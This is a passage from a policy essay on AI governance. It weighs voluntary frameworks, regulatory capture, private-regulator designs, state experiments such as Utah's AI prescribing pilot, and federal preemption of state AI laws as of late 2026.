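President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), also relies on voluntary cooperation. Officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can share these models with the government before sharing them with other trusted partners, whom the two sides choose together. The order expressly states that none of this authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

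A developer that stays out therefore breaks no rule. Liu (2026) writes in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that companies can depart from the framework without legal consequence, and that officially only reputation and public scrutiny can hold them to the process. Public scrutiny is difficult because the White House finished the framework by August but would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*.

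Events in June suggest why. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company took both offline days after unveiling them. Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, and said this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default.

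The government was not punishing either company for ignoring the framework, which officials had not yet finished. But a developer thinking of ignoring it now would remember that the government can restrict a release by other means. The framework is therefore a poor example of order without the state. It is also a poor example of the rule of law as Hayek understood it, because the threshold is secret and officials have decided which customers may use a particular company's model.

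The September accord, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is at least public. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

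The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories have now agreed to the following:

- by December 31, 2026, each will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

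Auditors could make conduct more visible, which is one of the conditions AI developers lack for enforcing rules without the state. But the auditors have no deadline, and a company may face no consequences for a bad audit.

Voluntary rules can become stronger when the government can withhold money or legal protection from those who don't follow them. Liu's example is a cybersecurity framework that NIST published in 2014. In 2017 the White House told federal agencies to use it, and agencies that used it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Government contractors then adopted it too, and Ohio and other states gave companies that used such a framework a defense in lawsuits over data breaches. President Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code from 2012, had no similar support. His administration drafted a law to make it enforceable, but no member of Congress would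 sponsor it. Liu thinks the government could use its own purchases of AI to strengthen voluntary AI rules as it did the NIST framework, though that would again be public pressure rather than private enforcement.

### Railway time, FINRA and ICANN

Private bodies have also governed whole industries. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, cite American railroads, stockbrokers and the internet's naming system. They argue that private bodies are good at technical coordination but need public authority for most other things.

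The railroads needed the least help enforcing their rules. In the early 1880s, American railroads ran on about 50 different local times, which confused passengers and made collisions more likely. The companies agreed on standard time zones through the General Time Convention and switched to them on November 18, 1883. Congress didn't write the zones into law until 1918. No one had to enforce the agreement, because no railroad had much to gain by keeping its own time once its neighbors had changed.

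The same companies were much slower to protect their workers. Brakemen joined freight cars by standing between them and guiding a metal link into place, and many lost fingers or were crushed. The car builders' association adopted a standard for automatic couplers in 1887, but many railroads put off the expense. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and coupling accidents fell sharply as the railroads fitted them. The delay was partly a coordination problem, since a new coupler was of limited use if the next car had an old one. But the railroads also had a reason to wait that they hadn't had with time zones, because they paid for the couplers while brakemen suffered most of the injuries.

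The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit, does restrain harm that is profitable. It writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Expulsion is a severe penalty because federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

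An industry association can fail to stop its members from harming outsiders when they profit from it, as FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, did. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The Justice Department and the SEC intervened, and in 1996 the association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

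The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system that directs a web address to the right computer. It worked under delegation from the US government until 2016, although Hadfield and Freedman describe that arrangement as current. ICANN has kept the system running since then because a network that used a different directory would cut its customers off from much of the internet.

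ICANN has had more trouble with fraud. Companies that sell web addresses earn fees from scammers as well as honest customers, so they have less reason to cooperate. For years their contracts with ICANN required them to investigate reports of abuse but didn't clearly require them to stop it. ICANN added that duty in April 2024 for addresses used in phishing, malware and similar attacks. It can cancel the accreditation of a company that refuses, and it relies on ordinary contract law and the courts if the company disputes the decision.

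## Market failure compared with government failure

Congress ended the railroads' long delay over automatic couplers, but that doesn't show it would do as well with AI. The economist Harold Demsetz criticized this kind of inference in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), where he called comparing a real market with an ideal alternative the "nirvana approach". He wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

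Demsetz's main target was Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that a free-enterprise economy would spend too little on invention, so the government or some other nonprofit body should pay for it. Demsetz replied that studying only the market cannot show whether a government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares this mistake to a skating judge giving the second contestant the prize after watching only the first.

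Demsetz also accused Arrow of expecting a free lunch. He argued that some kinds of insurance don't exist because they would cost more to provide than they are worth, just as miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up. He warned against policies that would work only if people were different, and pointed out that officials fear risk too, especially political risk.

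The iron ore comparison doesn't apply to harm to outsiders. Ore left in the ground is a loss mainly to the mine's owner, who has weighed it against the cost of digging. When an AI developer leaves out an expensive safeguard, outsiders may bear the loss, so the developer's decision doesn't show that the safeguard cost more than it was worth. Demsetz's demand is otherwise fair, and it applies to Depp's case against regulators as much as to the case against markets.

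### How regulation goes wrong

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules or agency meant to restrain it. George Stigler gave the standard explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year and brings four established companies $50 million each. Each company has good reason to spend millions defending the rule, but hardly any customer will take the time to oppose it over $2. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

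The usual example of regulatory capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airline routes and fares from 1938 and let no new airline join the major carriers for forty years. Congress ended that control in 1978 but kept the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The board's record is a strong argument against letting agencies choose companies and set prices, which Hayek also opposed. Capture can also make a safety agency too lenient. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

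Officials also get more blame for accidents than for lost benefits. In 1962 President Kennedy gave a medal to Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad. Reviewers don't get that kind of recognition for approving a good drug a year sooner, and patients who die waiting seldom know that an earlier approval could have saved them. People with AIDS were an exception. They knew which drugs they were waiting for, and after they protested outside the FDA in 1988, the agency sped up its approvals.

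AI developers have the opposite bias, because they earn money from a release and escape much of the harm. Suppose an official counts a dollar of harm as heavily as ten dollars of benefit. A developer keeps half of what its model is worth to society and expects to pay for 1% of the harm, because few victims can sue or because it is judgment-proof. Several models are ready for release, each worth between $200 million and $2 billion to society:

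| Expected harm from each model | Best decision | The official | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Release them all | Refuses any worth less than $500 million | Releases them all |
| $5 billion | Release none | Refuses them all | Releases them all |

In this example, the official's caution does damage only when the expected harm is modest, and the developer's optimism does damage only when the expected harm is very large. If a government requires approval for AI models, it should therefore do so only for the few that could cause a catastrophe, though someone still has to identify them.

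Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping but soon became mostly obsolete because of the personal computer. California nearly made a similar mistake with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had produced one of the best models of its time from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

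Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, because an agency can change a numerical threshold faster than a legislature can. But this flexibility gives companies less certainty, and Winter and Bullock think California's legislators probably put the threshold in the bill to reassure startups that the law would never reach them.

The Daily Economy essayist borrows Robert Higgs's idea of regime uncertainty, which is about this kind of uncertainty. Higgs noted that total net private investment in the United States from 1930 to 1940 was slightly negative. He argued that the later New Deal had frightened investors, citing surveys of business executives and the extra interest that lenders demanded on long-term corporate bonds. Other economists put more weight on monetary policy and cuts in government spending, particularly in explaining the recession of 1937–38.

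If Higgs is right, unpredictable rules do more damage than strict ones. A demanding safety standard creates little regime uncertainty if it stays the same for ten years. An administration creates a good deal of it, even without a licensing law, when it bars foreigners from using two new Anthropic models days after their release.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

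Sacks repeated the charge in March 2026, saying that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release models or sell chips. He conceded that its motive might be ideological rather than commercial, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). In August he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite the many safety rules they follow.

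Sacks made a more specific objection when Amodei published his plan for pacing AI in November. He wrote that compliance involves "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

He is right about fixed costs. In August, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. A $10 million compliance bill would be about 0.015% of that, but a third of the revenue of a startup with $30 million in sales. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process would require.

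Whether startups would have to pay depends on whom a rule covers. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Many of the laws it has backed exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Rep. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would cover only developers that spend heavily on AI research.

Exemptions for small companies weaken the charge of regulatory capture, but a small company can also release a dangerous model for anyone to download and modify. The exemptions may also stop protecting small companies over time. Dean Ball, a policy analyst sympathetic to Hayek, warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover much smaller companies once the frontier advances.

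Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of regulatory capture in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were swamping officials with technical material, their comments should contain more evidence than other people's. After allowing for length, they contained less. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. The study gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone, but it can't show whom officials listened to, and it doesn't cover private meetings or campaign money.

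Some people have used influence outside the comment process to oppose regulation. Kahn (2026) reports that technology billionaires persuaded President Trump to back off an executive order on AI in May 2026. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, New York's legislators replaced mandatory safety duties with transparency requirements in a bill whose co-sponsor had faced attack ads from Leading the Future, an industry-funded political committee. The committee had $31 million on hand at the end of June, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, and says it supports a "strong and thoughtful" national framework.

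AI companies influence policy, and in the clearest cases so far their influence has produced weaker rules or none. Sacks has a plausible account of how licensing could protect Anthropic, but he hasn't identified a competitor that any of Anthropic's proposals has kept out. Anthropic's motives matter less than he and Amodei suggest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the first for moral reasons and the second for profit. The bootleggers' profits were a good reason to examine such a law closely, but they didn't show that the law was bad.

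### The internet and nuclear power

Critics of regulation often contrast the internet, which the US government regulated lightly, with nuclear power, which they think it nearly destroyed with regulation. The Clinton administration announced in 1997 that the private sector should lead in electronic commerce, and American companies went on to dominate it. Winter and Bullock think this hands-off policy looks much better in hindsight than the home-taping law.

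The government still did a great deal for the internet. It paid for the early networks. The Federal Communications Commission made AT&T let customers connect other companies' equipment to its telephone lines, which made cheap modems possible. The commission also exempted internet providers from the per-minute charges that long-distance telephone companies paid.

Congress also gave online platforms an immunity that ordinary businesses don't have. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Under the common law, a bookseller who learns that a book is libelous and keeps selling it can be liable. Kenneth Zeran received death threats after an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements.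 He told AOL about them, but the posts kept coming. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 made the company immune even though he had warned it.

The internet grew up with few regulators and, because Congress had kept the courts out of many disputes, unusually few lawsuits. Its history is therefore poor evidence that courts can replace a regulator. Limiting lawsuits may have been good policy, since platforms that feared a suit over every post might have allowed far fewer posts. But Depp and Marinho are asking for something different, because they want AI developers to face liability for the damage they cause.

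The case against nuclear regulation starts with the deaths it may have caused. Winter and Bullock write that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheap nuclear power could have prevented. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, the German government closed reactors early, and power companies burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. These deaths draw less attention than deaths from a reactor accident would, because nobody can identify which people the extra pollution killed.

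It is less clear how much safety rules contributed to the decline of American nuclear construction. In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulations. Regulation may have caused some of the indirect expense, since inspections and late design changes also require supervision. But utilities also canceled reactors because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

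Nuclear power also had special treatment in the courts, because the Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability. Most opponents of AI regulation propose ordinary liability with no regulator, which neither precedent tests.

Winter and Bullock also point out that someone can believe governments over-regulated nuclear power stations without believing that private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes comparably useful to armies, governments will eventually regulate it, and will do so badly if they haven't prepared.

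### Designs that leave room for experiment

Several writers who take the knowledge problem seriously have tried to design public rules that allow trial and error, and Utah is already testing one such arrangement on patients:

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who tests | Who can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Government | Private regulators, which companies must hire | The private regulator, under a government license |
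| Verification organizations | Government | Licensed verifiers, if the developer chooses to use one | Nobody directly, but an unverified developer misses out on legal benefits |
| Radical optionality | Government, as evidence arrives | Developers, outside auditors and government evaluators | Nobody at first, and government later if it needs to |
| Epistemic humility | A legislature or agency | The agency, through trials and reviews | The agency, under rules that may expire |
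| Utah's prescribing pilot | The state | The company, with doctors checking | A doctor for each early prescription, and the state for the whole pilot |

**Regulatory markets.** In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark (the Anthropic co-founder who answered Sacks) develop an idea they first published in 2019. A government would set a goal, and companies would have to hire a licensed private regulator to make sure they met it. For example, the government might limit how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system may approve, and the bank's regulator might write software to sample its transactions continuously. Regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's goal, and could work in many countries at once.

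Private regulators might also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark want governments to audit private regulators by their results. An auditor can do that for fraud, which happens every day, but pandemics are rare enough that a private regulator could do a bad job of preventing them for twenty years and still have a perfect record.

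**Verification organizations.** A proposal by Hadfield and Freedman relies more on incentives. Freedman's organization, Fathom, promotes it. The government would decide which risks matter, such as self-harm or biological weapons, and license several independent verifiers to test for them. Hadfield and Freedman explain that under a bill introduced in Ohio, a developer that submits to verification would get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A court would assume that the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. The government could revoke the license of a verifier that misled it or whose methods became obsolete.

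Ball's version would offer developers more by protecting those that opt in to private oversight from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. He sees this as a Hayekian framework because it sets a process for solving problems instead of choosing a goal. He also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private oversight bodies.

Under the Ohio bill, a victim who found internal documents showing that a verified developer had ignored a danger could still win a lawsuit. Under Ball's proposal, a hospital hit by a cyberattack in which a criminal used a verified model might have no claim against the developer, so a lax verifier would do more damage than under the Ohio bill. Both proposals offer developers relief from liability, but a company that could never pay for the harm from a pandemic has little to gain from being relieved of liability for one.

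**Radical optionality.** Winter and Bullock want governments to hold off on detailed rules while spending heavily on the ability to write and enforce them. Developers would report to government and publish what isn't sensitive, and auditors would check both. The law would protect employees who report dangers, and some rules would take effect only if a stated event occurs. They say a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. Given what is at stake, they would accept a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure is wasted.

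Their plan depends on a government that prepares and acts in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposal for mandatory federal testing before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staffing. The institute also notes that four years after a law on reporting cyberattacks passed in 2022, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. An agency with plenty of staff might have the opposite problem and look for reasons to use its powers.

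In *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, the economist Lynne Kiesling and the law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee argue that agencies should act but treat every rule as provisional. They recommend expiry dates, pilot programs, retrospective reviews and rules that companies can opt out of at a price. They also think this approach makes unelected officials more legitimate, because an agency that keeps checking its rules stays open to evidence and to the public.

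Expiry dates create the kind of uncertainty Higgs described, because a company planning a ten-year investment under a three-year rule has to guess what comes next. Each renewal also gives lobbyists another chance to influence the rule. Provisional rules are also suitable only where people can survive the mistakes. An agency can revise a bad rule on car chargers after two years, but a bad rule on engineered viruses may allow a disaster before the agency can revise it.

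In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's system was already renewing prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications in the state.

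The stages limit the harm a mistake can do while the state learns, but they can't reveal rare harms. If none of the first 500 patients has a serious reaction, the state can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%. That is enough assurance for acne cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart. The doctors may also start approving prescriptions without much thought, and a state that wants to attract AI companies may be slow to end a pilot.

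Utah's pilot loosens an old restriction on who may prescribe, which should please people who want fewer rules. But it is safe enough to try largely because a public authority chose which drugs it covers and what stages it goes through.

### One national rule or competing states

Kiesling and Lee see the American states as a larger version of the same experiment. California, Florida and Texas chose different rules on who may own electric car charging stations. Florida first let utilities build them at their customers' expense, then changed its policy in 2024 because of worries about competition. Other states can learn from all three. Wood and his co-authors want a federal structure for AI for similar reasons.

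Thierer and the Daily Economy essayist also draw on the knowledge problem, but they want Congress to override the states. Supporters of an override fear that a company will face fifty sets of rules, or that the strictest state will in effect regulate the whole country.

Hayek's *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism* (1939) partly supports both sides. He argued that when goods, people and money can move freely within a federation, a state that imposes costly rules will lose business to its neighbors. He wanted the federation to stop states from obstructing trade, but he didn't expect the central government to take over the regulation that states could no longer sustain, because people in different states would agree on too little.

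Hayek's mechanism of competition between states works less well for AI models. A company can avoid a state's tax on factories by building elsewhere, but it can't avoid California's rules on frontier models by moving to Texas if it still wants Californian customers. A California law may then burden Texans, who never voted on it. A model allowed by a more lenient state may also harm Californians.

State experiments are therefore most useful where the costs and benefits stay mostly within the state, as they do when Utah lets software prescribe acne cream to its own residents. The argument for a national rule is stronger for training and releasing frontier models, but it doesn't show that the rule should be light. Congress would stop the experiments without setting a national rule if it only barred the states from acting.

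### The legal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute broadly overrides state AI laws. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pass such a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. By November Republicans were seeking support for another version, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

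Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how President Trump then tried to restrain the states by other means. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC invited comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued throughout that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state AI laws.

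The courts haven't settled the question. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one based on notices. The change gave the administration much of what it wanted.

The leading bill in Congress now leaves more authority to the states. A June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees. The introduced version would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses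 that use AI, or protections for children.

In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. A developer would then have one national minimum and possibly several stricter state laws to follow, which is much closer to what Kiesling and Lee want than to what Thierer wants. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Until Congress passes something, California's SB 53 and the other state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or the states change them.
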